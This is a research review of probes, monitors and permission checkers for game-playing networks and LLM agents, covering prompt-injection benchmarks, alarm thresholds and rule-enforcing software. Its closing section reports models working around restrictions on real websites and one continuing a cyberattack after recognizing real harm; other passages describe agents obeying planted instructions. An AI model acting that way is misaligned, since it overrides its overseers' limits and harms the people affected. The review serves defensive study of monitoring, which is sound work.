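| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 66% | 99% |
| 10% | 5% | 97% |
| 25% | 1% | 97% |

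At a replacement rate of 1 per cent, about 55 per cent of 60-move games have no moves replaced. So roughly three-quarters of the games with at least one replacement later included an illegal move. Replacing moves with the legal move the model ranked lowest gave similar results.

This is a severe failure under a small change, but Vafa and colleagues measured only outputs. The championship model's internal board representation may have become wrong after an unusual move, or it may have stayed correct while patterns learned from expert play determined the next move. Probing the board representation just after each replacement would help distinguish these explanations.

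Balogh and Jelasity used a probe to decode the board in their chess experiments. They checked whether the illegal moves that the models made against an opponent that tried to mislead the probe would have been legal on the decoded board. If a model had been acting on that board, nearly all of its illegal moves should have been legal there, but only 2 to 19 per cent were in the models trained on at least 8 million games.

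These models therefore weren't following the decoded board, so they are the best candidate among the game studies for a network with a representation it ignores. Whether the decoded board was accurate is less clear. Most moves are illegal on most boards, so even a badly wrong board would have ruled out many of the models' mistakes. The last-layer probe may also have missed the board that the network actually used.

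Many of the chess models, especially those trained to predict all legal moves at once, also became very unreliable after 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. Because the rules of chess don't change at that point, Balogh and Jelasity take the sudden decline as a sign that the models don't rely on an abstract board. The maze model Stan likewise failed on texts longer than its training mazes.

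### One network with several sets of rules

A change of rules is harder to handle than an unusual position because the same sequence of moves can then lead to different boards. Chawla and colleagues trained one network on a mixture of ordinary Othello and a variant called NoMidFlip, in which a player who outflanks a line of discs flips only the two at its ends. Many openings are legal in both games, so the network's predictions have to account for both.

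The network keeps track of two things: the boards for both ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip, and how likely each game is. The researchers traced the second signal to three components in layers 4 and 5 and edited them during openings that fitted both games. Of the probability the network gave to moves legal in only one game, the share on moves legal in ordinary Othello was 48 per cent without an edit, 68 per cent after an edit towards Othello and 1 per cent after an edit towards NoMidFlip. Editing a different attention head in layer 5 made no difference.

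When the researchers switched these components off, the total probability of valid moves fell only from 0.999 to 0.964, but the probability of moves that were valid only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0115. A network can lose much of its ability to distinguish which rules apply while its average score stays high, because the games mostly allow the same moves. A test of an agent's permissions could miss the same fault if most of its cases involved actions that every policy allows.

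The network behaved differently when the second game was DelFlank, in which players may place a disc next to any of their own, and outflanked discs disappear. Random DelFlank games soon include a move that Othello forbids. Chawla and colleagues estimate that of 20 million training games, about 19,500 were still legal under both sets of rules at move 5, about 19 at move 10, and at most one after move 12. On longer sequences legal in both games, the layer 5 probe for the Othello board was about 99 per cent accurate, compared with about 67 per cent for the DelFlank probe.

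This suggests that the representation has become wrong or that the network has stopped maintaining it. An outdated probe explains this less completely, because the same probe's accuracy rose to 77 per cent when the researchers pushed the layer 2 activations towards DelFlank. The push also changed the network's moves. It achieved about three-quarters of the possible improvement in predicting moves valid in DelFlank early in the game, and about 30 per cent by move 30. An edit can therefore move a network part of the way from one learned rule for valid moves to another, which edits to the board alone did not do.

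Dropping the DelFlank board was reasonable given the training data, since a long sequence that fits both games almost certainly comes from Othello. But the same behavior could undermine enforcement. An agent that has nearly always carried out a series of steps under a permissive policy may stop tracking what a stricter policy forbids, even if the stricter policy applies when the agent is deployed.

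Iago, the variant that keeps Othello's rules but scrambles the names of the squares, shows most clearly how a probe can become outdated. The average cosine similarity between the probe directions for Othello and Iago was 0.03, the same as for random directions. After a single rotation in each layer to align the two sets, it was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions aligned the same way. The network predicted moves almost perfectly in both games. An engineer who applied the Othello probe to an Iago game would find hardly any trace of the board and might wrongly conclude that the network had lost it, because the network's representation of the board was the same except for a rotation.

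Finding the rotation required paired examples from both games. An engineer who doesn't know that the inputs have changed won't have these pairs, and may not be able to tell whether a low score means that the action is safe or that the probe is outdated.

### Unreachable boards in tic-tac-toe

A tic-tac-toe board with four Xs and one O cannot arise in a proper game, because the players alternate. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* tested small language models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, on 5,000 such unreachable boards. The models had learned through rewards to choose moves on boards that can occur. Probes separated the unreachable boards from legal ones with an AUROC of 1.00 at every sampled layer, yet the models still proposed moves just as they did on legal boards.

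Part of that perfect score comes from counting pieces, as the researchers acknowledge. There are 19,683 ways to fill nine squares with X, O or nothing, of which 5,478 can occur in a game. Of the 14,205 that cannot, only 568 have a plausible number of each piece, such as boards on which both players have completed a line. A program that only counted pieces would therefore catch 96 per cent of unreachable boards, and its AUROC on a representative sample would be about 0.98.

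The study's main control tested whether the probe had simply memorised its examples. The researchers shuffled the labels 999 times and refitted a probe each time. The AUROC never exceeded 0.56, which rules out simple memorisation. Shuffling also breaks the link between labels and piece counts, so this control can't show whether the probe was counting pieces. The AUROC was already 1.00 before the models were trained on the game, so they didn't acquire this signal by learning to play.

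The models did not act on information that was present, but it would be unfair to call this a failure, because nobody had trained them to flag impossible boards and filling an empty square is a sensible response to a request for a move. The researchers offer the result as an illustration, not as evidence about how models encode constraints. It does show that a perfect probe score on unfamiliar inputs does not guarantee that the model will treat those inputs differently.

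### Probes for faulty tool calls

Research on software agents has mostly tested for a related property, whether a tool call is correct. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) gave 18 open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters 750 tasks each from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. They recorded activations from every fifth layer at the last token of each finished call, and trained linear probes to separate correct calls from faulty ones. They excluded models that got 80 per cent or fewer of the calls right.

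Probes on most of the remaining models had an AUROC above 0.80 at most layers. They worked best in the middle to late layers. The AUROC was about 0.06 higher in models with 70 billion parameters than in those with about 8 billion. Differences in skill don't seem to explain this gap, since accuracy at the task explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how well the probes worked among the nine smaller models.

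A program can catch some of the errors without a probe, by rejecting calls that it cannot parse or that name a tool that doesn't exist. A payment of 500 instead of 50 would pass these checks, and a probe could help most with errors like this.

Yeats and colleagues also tested their probes on kinds of error absent from training. For example, they trained probes on calls with wrong values or missing parameters and tested them on calls with arguments of the wrong type or invented names, then did the reverse. For many models, the probes' AUROC was above 0.75 in both directions, and it was about 0.05 to 0.1 higher for larger models than for smaller ones. This suggests that the probes detect some general signal that a call is wrong. They did much better than the probes of Balp-Straffon and colleagues, which fell to or near chance on new categories of instruction.

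The samples were small, however. The researchers kept 30 per cent of the tasks for testing, which is 225 calls, so a model that is right 90 per cent of the time makes only about 22 errors. The tasks were also short and had clearly described tools. A correct call can still be forbidden, as when an agent deletes exactly the file that a planted instruction named.

In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) tested probes on longer tasks and under attack. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle office work, banking, travel and messages. They trained the probes only on ordinary runs, then tested them on ordinary runs and under three attack conditions: prompt injection, tool poisoning and system override. A step counted as an error if the agent's calls didn't match the reference solution. They kept all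 records of each task on the same side of the train-test split, so no probe was tested on a task it had been trained on.

For comparison, the researchers scored each call by token entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens and low when it strongly favours one. This measure needs no training. Under prompt injection and tool poisoning, each probe's AUROC stayed within 0.04 of its value on ordinary runs. System override caused the largest changes:

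| Model | Probe, ordinary runs | Probe, system override | Entropy, ordinary runs | Entropy, system override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash (9B) | 0.699 | 0.621 | 0.718 | 0.711 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.621 | 0.575 | 0.799 | 0.782 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.695 | 0.431 | 0.736 | 0.758 |

The probe on Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.431, meaning it ranked correct calls as more suspicious than faulty ones slightly more often than not. Its differences from entropy and two other measures of the model's uncertainty remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. No other difference between a probe and an uncertainty measure did.

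Bhandari and Lingthep do not establish why the probe failed. Entropy still worked, so the model's computation still carried information about which calls were wrong. This makes an outdated probe a more likely explanation than a complete loss of the signal. But the probe read the last token before the call, while entropy is computed from the tokens of the call itself, so the information may not yet have been present at the token the probe read. Refitting the probe on other tasks with system overrides could help distinguish between these explanations.

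The probes were also rather weak to begin with. They were trained on about 340 ordinary steps per model, and most predictions came from separate probes for each step of a task, which left even less data for each probe. They used only the final layer, which Yeats and colleagues found was not the best. A better probe might have stayed accurate under the overrides. Even so, someone relying on the ordinary score of 0.695 would not have expected the drop.

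### What a near-perfect score can measure

A probe can also appear to fail under new conditions because it never detected the intended property. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that uses screenshots and text to operate websites. They replayed 80 recorded tasks from the Mind2Web benchmark and added a malicious instruction at one step of each, placing it in an on-screen banner, the text description of the page, or the output of a tool. They then tested whether linear probes could distinguish the altered steps from clean ones.

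For the visible banners, the AUROC was 0.998 on 20 held-out tasks. But every altered screenshot had a banner and no clean one did, so a probe could have reached that score just by detecting banners. The researchers therefore drew three harmless banners in the same place, with the same font and colour. One contained gibberish of the same length, one contained an ordinary instruction that a website might display, and one was a plain coloured rectangle.

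The probe separated gibberish banners from clean screens about as well as it did malicious banners. When it ranked malicious banners against gibberish, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its AUROC included 0.5, so it may have done no better than chance. With only 20 pairs, the interval also allowed for a moderate ability to tell them apart. The 0.998 score is good evidence that the probe detects this kind of banner, but the test can't determine whether the probe responds to malicious content at all.

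On the two kinds of text attack, the probes had AUROCs of 0.705 and 0.771. A classifier that used four numbers about each step, and no activations, scored 1.000. One of those numbers was the difference in length between the prompt and its clean counterpart, which is zero for every clean step and positive for every altered one, so the test could be solved from that number alone. This classifier would be useless in practice because a real monitor has no clean copy to compare against. The probes evidently didn't fully exploit the length difference, but we can't tell from their scores how much they relied on length and how much on meaning.

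The labels recorded only that a malicious instruction was present. Each replay continued with the correct recorded history whatever the model produced, so the experiment couldn't measure whether the agent would have obeyed. An enforcement system would have to tell whether an agent that has read a planted instruction is about to follow it or carry on with its work.

### From a ranking to an alarm

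Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, used a probe to predict whether an agent would follow a planted instruction. This comes closer to detecting a forbidden action than any test of faulty calls. The agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B, worked on AgentDojo tasks and attempted each case ten times. The probe read the agent's average activation just after the agent received the planted text. It had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold meant to raise false alarms in at most 5 per cent of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the planted instruction at least once.

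Part of the difficulty is that false alarms accumulate. If each of n safe attempts has a probability p of setting off the alarm, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a probe has a false alarm rate of 5 per cent per attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten attempts is about 40 per cent. Keeping that chance to 5 per cent would require a false alarm rate of about 0.5 per cent per attempt. A probe can rank most examples well and still be of little use at such a strict threshold.

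Thresholds can also stop working even when the scores still rank cases well. Two of Gao's monitors had thresholds meant to give false alarms in 10 per cent of AgentDojo cases, but the rates on the test cases were 18.7 and 20.0 per cent. This is a mild case of a probe becoming outdated, because the direction still separates the groups but the scores have shifted.

Choosing a reliable threshold takes more data than it may seem. Suppose an engineer sets the threshold at the highest score among m safe cases. The chance that none of those cases falls in the top fraction α of all safe scores is (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep this chance below δ, the engineer needs

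m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

Keeping the false alarm rate to at most 5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, requires 59 independent safe cases. A 10 per cent limit requires 29. In a separate test with web agents, Gao had 23, too few to set a threshold for the monitor, despite an AUROC of 0.874. Even 59 cases do not guarantee that the probe will catch a given share of violations, or that the false alarm limit will hold for safe cases of a different kind.

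Monitors that combined activations with visible information did better on two other tasks. At the 5 per cent setting, they caught 64 per cent of high-stakes inputs and 72 per cent of requests that a model went on to refuse. The AgentDojo result also rests on slightly fewer violations than the minimum of 40 that Gao set in advance. None of the four settings met his full standard for a usable alarm.

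### Before calling a probe robust

A probe for forbidden actions should first work on types of rules it was not trained on. A researcher might train it on rules about deleting files and making payments, then test it on rules about sharing personal data. Each type needs permitted and forbidden versions of the same action. Yeats and colleagues came closest to this with their held-out errors, but all their tasks had the same style. Steps in the same task also share names and wording, so each task should be used only for training or only for testing, as Bhandari and Lingthep did.

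Next, the probe should beat classifiers that use only surface features, such as the words of the prompt, its length or the number of pieces on a board. The comparison must use what was visible at the moment the probe took its reading. Gao explains what a win would mean. Activations A are a fixed function of the visible input O, so once O is known they add no information about the outcome Y:

I(Y; A | O) = 0

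An ideal classifier of the full input would do at least as well as any probe. A probe that beats a word counter may be benefiting from the model's processing of the text, which is useful, but it hasn't found information that the text lacks. Researchers should also compare probes with measures that take little compute, such as token entropy, which did better than the trained probes for all three of Bhandari and Lingthep's models.

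Matched controls are a narrower test than a baseline. Gibberish banners can show that a probe is just detecting banners, but not that it reacts to any sentence in the imperative. To test for the latter, Li, Fan and Zhuang recommend at least 20 different harmless instructions, though their own experiment used five.

The hardest test uses an opponent who knows about the safeguard and adapts to it. For a monitor, the opponent searches for an input on which the agent breaks the rule while the probe's score stays below the threshold. An input that lowers the score without causing a violation does not count as a successful attack. The engineer should set the threshold before the search begins and repeat the search after every repair. The studies of agents did not include this test. Li, Fan and Zhuang place such opponents outside their scope, Gao makes no claim about them, and Bhandari and Lingthep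 used a fixed set of attack conditions.

How often a chess model makes illegal moves can depend heavily on its opponent. One of Balogh and Jelasity's models, trained on 10 million random games, made legal moves more than 99.7 per cent of the time on ordinary test games. In full games, it made an illegal move in 17 per cent of those against an opponent that played the model's own favourite legal moves, and in 67 per cent of those against one that moved at random. The figure was 97 per cent against a third opponent, which chose whichever legal move gave the model the highest probability of an illegal reply.

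Starting games from familiar openings also concealed some of the weakness. Against that third opponent, a model trained on 16 million human games made an illegal move in about 39 per cent of games that began from openings in its training data, 67 per cent of those that began after 20 random legal moves, and 86 per cent of those that began after 60.

An opponent that adapts to the wrong target can expose fewer failures than one that doesn't adapt. Against the model trained on random games, the opponent that tried to mislead the board probe succeeded less often than random play did. A tester who used only that attack would have greatly overestimated the model's reliability, so anyone claiming robustness should report which attacks failed and how strong those attacks were against other targets.

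## Enforcing rules in deployed agents from inside and outside the network

The easiest way to give an agent a rule is to write it in the prompt, but the rule then works only if the model obeys it. Dong, Lu and colleagues measured how often models break such rules, using invented user profiles. Five DeepSeek and Claude models prepared a product offer, in most cases after reading a planted memo that listed the user's age, gender, income and occupation as required. The prompt restricted the use of these details in 90 sessions, and in 40 of them the model still copied at least one into its tool call. The strictest wording, which gave the rule priority over any memo, reduced this to 8 of 30 sessions. The three Claude models accounted for all 8, though each DeepSeek model had only six such sessions.

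### Three places for a safeguard

Suppose an agent may read an archive but must never delete it. Besides stating the rule in the prompt, an engineer can enforce it in three places. Steering inside the network can make the agent less likely to write the delete command. A probe alongside the network can read its activations and trigger a further check when the probe's score passes a threshold. A program outside the network can examine each finished tool call and allow or block it.

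| Place | What the safeguard needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Inside (steering) | A direction that suppresses the forbidden action and little else | The action keeps some probability, or permitted actions suffer too |
| Beside (probe and check) | A direction that separates risky moments from safe ones, and a threshold | The probe misses a case, or the check it triggers gives the wrong answer |
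| Outside (program) | The rule in a form a program can apply, and every fact the rule depends on | The rule omits a case, or blocks legitimate work that nobody foresaw |

Only the outside program can guarantee that a call doesn't run, because it can block the call regardless of the probability the model gave it. Like an action mask, it works even if the network has learned nothing about the rule. But the guarantee covers only what the rule expresses, and only calls that pass through the program.

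Training can also put a permission check inside the network. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, trained three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to write a permission decision before every answer or tool call. The prompt labels the user, the documents and the tools with permissions. The model writes down which permissions the request needs, which ones the user has, and whether they match. If X is the prompt, T the written decision and Y the answer or call, then

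π(Y, T | X) = π(T | X) × π(Y | X, T)

On authorised tool-calling tasks, the models were 94.5 to 96.1 per cent accurate, about the same as after ordinary training on those tasks. Some other abilities declined more, with Mistral 7B scoring 57.0 per cent on MMLU, compared with 67.3 after ordinary training. Li, Liu and colleagues report that unauthorised requests almost never succeeded.

The second factor in the formula is a probability, so a model could still write "denied" and then make the call. A small outside program could prevent this by refusing to run any call that follows a written denial. The program couldn't correct a wrong decision, and someone would still have to label every document and tool.

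### A probe that triggers a reasoning step

In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (August 2026), Dong, Liu and colleagues tested a safeguard that runs alongside the network. Their agents worked on AgentDojo tasks in which tool results, such as emails, sometimes contained an attacker's instructions. A linear probe had to detect any such instruction in the latest tool result, even if the agent did not go on to obey it. The probe read the activations just before the model began to write, so a detection could still change what the model did next.

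The researchers trained each probe on 8 combinations of task type, attack wording and system prompt, then tested it on 16 combinations in which all three were new. Across eight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, the AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.98. These figures are slightly inflated, because the researchers picked the best layer for each model by its score on the same 16 combinations. Predicting whether an attack would succeed was harder, and a probe trained to do this on Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.89.

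The signal often failed to change what the agent did. Dong, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge Qwen3-8B's written reasoning and next action on 634 turns where the probe had correctly flagged a planted instruction. In 31 per cent of turns, the reasoning never mentioned a risk. In 47 per cent, the reasoning identified the risk, but the model did not respond effectively. The model both rejected the planted instruction and acted safely in only 22 per cent.

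When the probe's score passes 0.5, the defence software begins the model's reasoning with a short passage, and the model continues from there. The passage is a warning that a tool result may contain a planted task, followed by a decision not to carry out that task and to return to the user's original request. The software also adds the passage on the next three turns, in case the attack takes effect later.

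Dong, Liu and colleagues tested this on six models, with 3,408 attacks on each and 291 runs without attacks. The attacks came from eight of the hardest combinations. For comparison, they also added the passage on every turn, and separately tried putting a safety reminder in every tool result. Each cell gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, followed by the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack:

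| Model | No defence | Reminder in tool results | Passage on every turn | Passage when the probe fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 / 65.6 | 18.2 / 68.0 | 3.6 / 54.3 | 2.9 / 69.1 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.7 / 50.7 | 8.5 / 47.9 | 2.3 / 29.2 | 3.2 / 50.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2 / 93.8 | 7.6 / 90.7 | 2.7 / 82.6 | 3.0 / 88.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6 / 92.4 | 0.1 / 89.0 | 0.0 / 82.4 | 0.0 / 89.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 44.0 / 70.6 | 15.0 / 66.3 | 7.0 / 56.0 | 7.0 / 66.8 |
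| Gemma-4-31B | 6.9 / 91.4 | 0.0 / 93.5 | 0.0 / 91.1 | 0.0 / 91.8 |

The passage provides the protection, since it works about as well when used on every turn as when the probe selects the turns. The probe reduces the harm to ordinary tasks. Their completion fell by as much as 21.5 percentage points with the passage on every turn, but by at most 5.6 points with the probe. The probe needs little computation, because it only takes a weighted sum of activations the model has already produced. On the two largest models, however, the plain reminder did about as well as the probe and passage together.

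In 4,260 runs of Qwen3-8B at various thresholds, attacks succeeded 108 times even after the probe had fired. In one case, the user had asked for a French restaurant in Paris that opens on Sundays. The model picked a restaurant in its reasoning and planned to give the user the details, but its next action was to send the email that the attacker wanted. A program that blocked emails to addresses the user hadn't approved would have stopped that email.

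It is also unclear how well the probe would resist an attacker who knew about it. When another model rewrote the planted text until the agent obeyed it, the probe's AUROC was still at least 0.99 on both models tested. But the text was rewritten only to mislead the agent, not to keep the probe's score low as well, and Dong, Liu and colleagues don't claim robustness against attacks that do both.

The probe may detect directives in general rather than malicious ones in particular. The researchers compared its scores with how strongly each model endorsed each of 128 possible explanations. For Qwen3-8B, the best match was that a tool result contains a directive about how to respond. Some legitimate tasks involve such directives, including one in AgentDojo where the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a landlord's notice. Blocking every flagged turn could make that task impossible.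 When the probe is used as a trigger instead, a flag only makes the agent reason about whose instructions it is following.

### Why rare violations call for a second check

The case for using a probe as a trigger becomes stronger when violations are rare. Suppose agents make a million tool calls, of which 1,000 are forbidden. A probe detects 95 per cent of forbidden calls and wrongly flags 1 per cent of permitted ones:

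| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Permitted calls | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All calls | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms, or 8.7 per cent, are correct. If the probe blocked every flagged call, it would stop more than ten permitted calls for each forbidden one. Users would probably complain, and engineers might raise the threshold until the probe detected far fewer violations.

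If the alarm triggers a second check instead, a false alarm only delays a permitted call, as long as the check gives the right answer. The check can be slow or expensive because it handles only about 1 per cent of calls. If it rejected 90 per cent of the forbidden calls it received and 2 per cent of the permitted ones, it would reject 855 forbidden calls and about 200 permitted ones, so about four in five rejections would be right.

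The second check can't catch the 50 forbidden calls that the probe missed, and in this example it lets through another 95. Lowering the probe's threshold would send more violations to the second check. If the probe detected 99 per cent of forbidden calls but flagged 5 per cent of permitted ones, the second check would stop 891 forbidden calls instead of 855, but it would reject about 1,000 permitted calls instead of 200. These figures assume that the two checks make unrelated errors. The second check helps much less if the same misleading text causes both to err.

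This problem can be hard to see in benchmarks because they contain so many attacks. In the AgentDojo runs of Dong, Liu and colleagues, between 13 and 23 per cent of turns followed a planted instruction, depending on the model. If 15 per cent of calls were forbidden, about 94 per cent of the alarms from the probe in the example would be correct, even though the probe would be no better at telling forbidden calls from allowed ones.

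### Programs that approve or block each call

An outside program has to decide from the call and from whatever it knows about the situation. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe software that runs between an agent and its tools and makes this decision with a permission function:

D(tool, arguments, state, policy) = allow, ask or deny

For the archive, the tool might be "delete" and the argument a file path. The state includes the agent's current mode, such as read-only, and the policy is the set of rules. "Ask" sends the call to a person or to the host application for approval. The function applies its rules in a fixed order:

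1. Deny any call that fails a built-in safety check.
2. In read-only mode, deny any tool that can change something.
3. Deny any call that matches a prohibition set for this run.
4. Apply the first matching rule from the host application or, if there is none, from the current mode.
5. If no rule matches, ask when the tool requires confirmation and allow the call when it doesn't.

The order of the steps settles conflicts between rules. A prohibition on deleting the archive belongs at step 3, so a broader rule at step 4 that lets the agent delete project files can't override it. Step 5 is a weakness because it allows any call that no rule covers, unless the tool requires confirmation. If nobody wrote a rule about moving the archive's files, for example, the agent could empty the archive that way.

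The function also depends on the information it receives. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, a customer-support agent may look up a customer, search for help articles and draft a reply, but it may send the reply only if the call includes a confidence value of at least 0.9. The model supplies that value, so if it is wrongly confident or a customer's message has misled it, it could write a number high enough to pass. A rule based on the recipient or on a person's approval would be harder to get around. Jin and colleagues give no measurements of how well their system works.

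Some rules depend on what the agent has already done. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, built a checker that counts how often the agent has used each permission. With this checker, widening a permission can block a legitimate task as well as allow a forbidden one. Suppose an agent may delete file B once and file A once, and the checker searches these permissions in that order. An engineer then widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer delete B, but it can delete A a second time.

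Agenra also records where data came from. In its main example, an agent has to send Alice a cleaned version of a private report once. The checker confirms that the text is public, that the address came from an approved directory, and that the agent hasn't already tried to send it. A computer-checked proof covers the checker's core, but not the tools or the code that translates the policy.

In tests with planted instructions, an agent based on Qwen sent the private version in 15 of 20 runs without a guard and in none with Agenra. A simpler, handwritten guard also stopped all of these messages. Under attack, the agent completed only 5 of 20 tasks with either guard or with none, compared with 5 of 5 when there was no attack.

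The same project shows that a checker can't enforce a rule missing from its policy. The original policy required the message to contain public text, but didn't require that text to come from the cleaned report. When Shivakumar and colleagues replayed calls that agents had proposed, the checker allowed five calls that broke this unstated requirement. It rejected all five after they added a rule about the text's origin. But the new rule covered only the previous step, so cleaned text from somebody else's document could still pass until they added another rule.

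### Policies that meet unfamiliar conditions

A policy that is too narrow lets forbidden calls through, while one that is too strict blocks ordinary work. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured both problems. In its system, a language model fills in a fixed form about each proposed call, including whether an argument came from an untrusted source. A program, not the language model, then applies the policy to the form and allows or denies the call, but a wrong entry in the form can still lead to a wrong decision.

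GPT-5.5 drafted the policies from tool descriptions, harmless tasks and examples of attacks, and people reviewed the drafts. A solver then searched for any way of filling in the form that would satisfy a policy but break a security requirement. This search can prove that a policy meets the stated requirements, but not that the requirements include everything the user wants.

With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the agent, the researchers tested policies on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks often require the agent to act on information it finds along the way:

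| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 76.7% |
| Written for AgentDyn | 0.7% | 60.0% |
| Written for AgentDojo | 0.0% | 10.0% |

On AgentDyn, the policy written for AgentDojo stopped every attack, but it also stopped the agent from doing most of its work. The reverse transfer had a similar effect: on AgentDojo, the agent completed 75.5 per cent of tasks with policies written for that benchmark and 22.4 per cent with those written for AgentDyn. Even the better results may overstate how well the policies work, because the researchers divided task-attack pairs between policy writing and testing, so the same user task could appear in both.

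Robots have a further problem because their safety filters rely on sensors and a simplified model of motion. In *SAFTER*, Cinun and Hu (2026) built a filter for a four-legged robot that walks between obstacles. For each proposed command, the filter predicts the path the robot would take if it braked, and compares that path with 120 laser distance readings at 20 future moments. If the robot might be unable to stop safely, the filter makes the smallest change to the command that satisfies its safety condition.

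On simulated maps similar to those in training, but with more obstacles, the robot reached its goal in 98.8 per cent of trials. Success fell to 88.6 per cent when the passages were narrower, and to 61.4 per cent when the obstacles also had new sizes and shapes and stood closer together. In every failed trial, the robot hit an obstacle or a boundary wall, or fell over. The filter's mathematical guarantee applies to a continuous model of the robot and to the moments the filter samples, but the real controller issues commands only ten times a second.

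These figures measure the trained network and the filter together, so they don't show how often the filter itself failed. They show that a system can fail in more than a third of trials even when its filter is backed by a proof. Most of the other methods did worse on the hardest map, and one fell from 93.8 per cent on the easiest map to zero on the hardest.

The filter also helped to train the network. On the training maps, the robot succeeded in 95.1 per cent of trials with the filter off and 99.7 per cent with it on. The agents that learned Snake under a shield had lost much more performance when the shield was removed. During Cinun and Hu's training, each update accounted for how the filter would change the proposed command. When they omitted that calculation but kept the filter, success on the hardest map fell from 61.4 to 6.2 per cent.

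### Giving the model the list of legal moves

A program that can work out which actions are allowed can also list them for the model before it chooses. According to *ChessBench* (2026), Claude's summary of results from a chess benchmark, giving Claude Opus the list of legal moves raised the share of its moves that were legal from 8 to 73 per cent. The text-game agents of Che, Yan and colleagues also did much better when the prompt listed the valid actions.

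The chess result is about whether the model's moves were legal, and does not show that it chose stronger ones. The summary attributes the improvement to the model's lack of an adequate internal representation of the board, but the test can't establish this, because the model might represent the pieces correctly and still fail to work out which moves the rules allow.

Even with a list of the legal moves in the prompt, 27 per cent of the moves were illegal. The model may fail to use the list, but a program that accepts only moves on the list would reject every illegal one. The two work well together, because including the list in the prompt should reduce the number of moves the program has to reject.

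### What agents do when they meet a restriction

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. In most of these cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

This behaviour alone doesn't show how the model represented the restriction internally. The network may have represented it as a technical fault to get past, or as a prohibition that it then violated.

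Changing a model's input can help narrow down the explanations for its behavior. In its September 2026 assessment of cybersecurity tests in which models had broken into real systems, Anthropic edited one transcript to add clearer signs that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 continued the attack, even though it acknowledged that real harm was now more likely. The model had evidently recognized the danger in that run, but the experiment doesn't show which internal signals led to the attack.

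Because models tend to work around restrictions, it also matters what an outside program does after it denies a call. Agentao returns a message telling the model not to attempt the same action by other means. That message is a rule in a prompt, so the model may ignore it and look for a tool that the policy doesn't cover. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a stricter response for test environments. When a classifier detects that a model is trying to escape, or has unexpectedly gained internet access, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task prevents the agent from trying another route, but it also makes each false alarm much more disruptive than an extra reasoning step.
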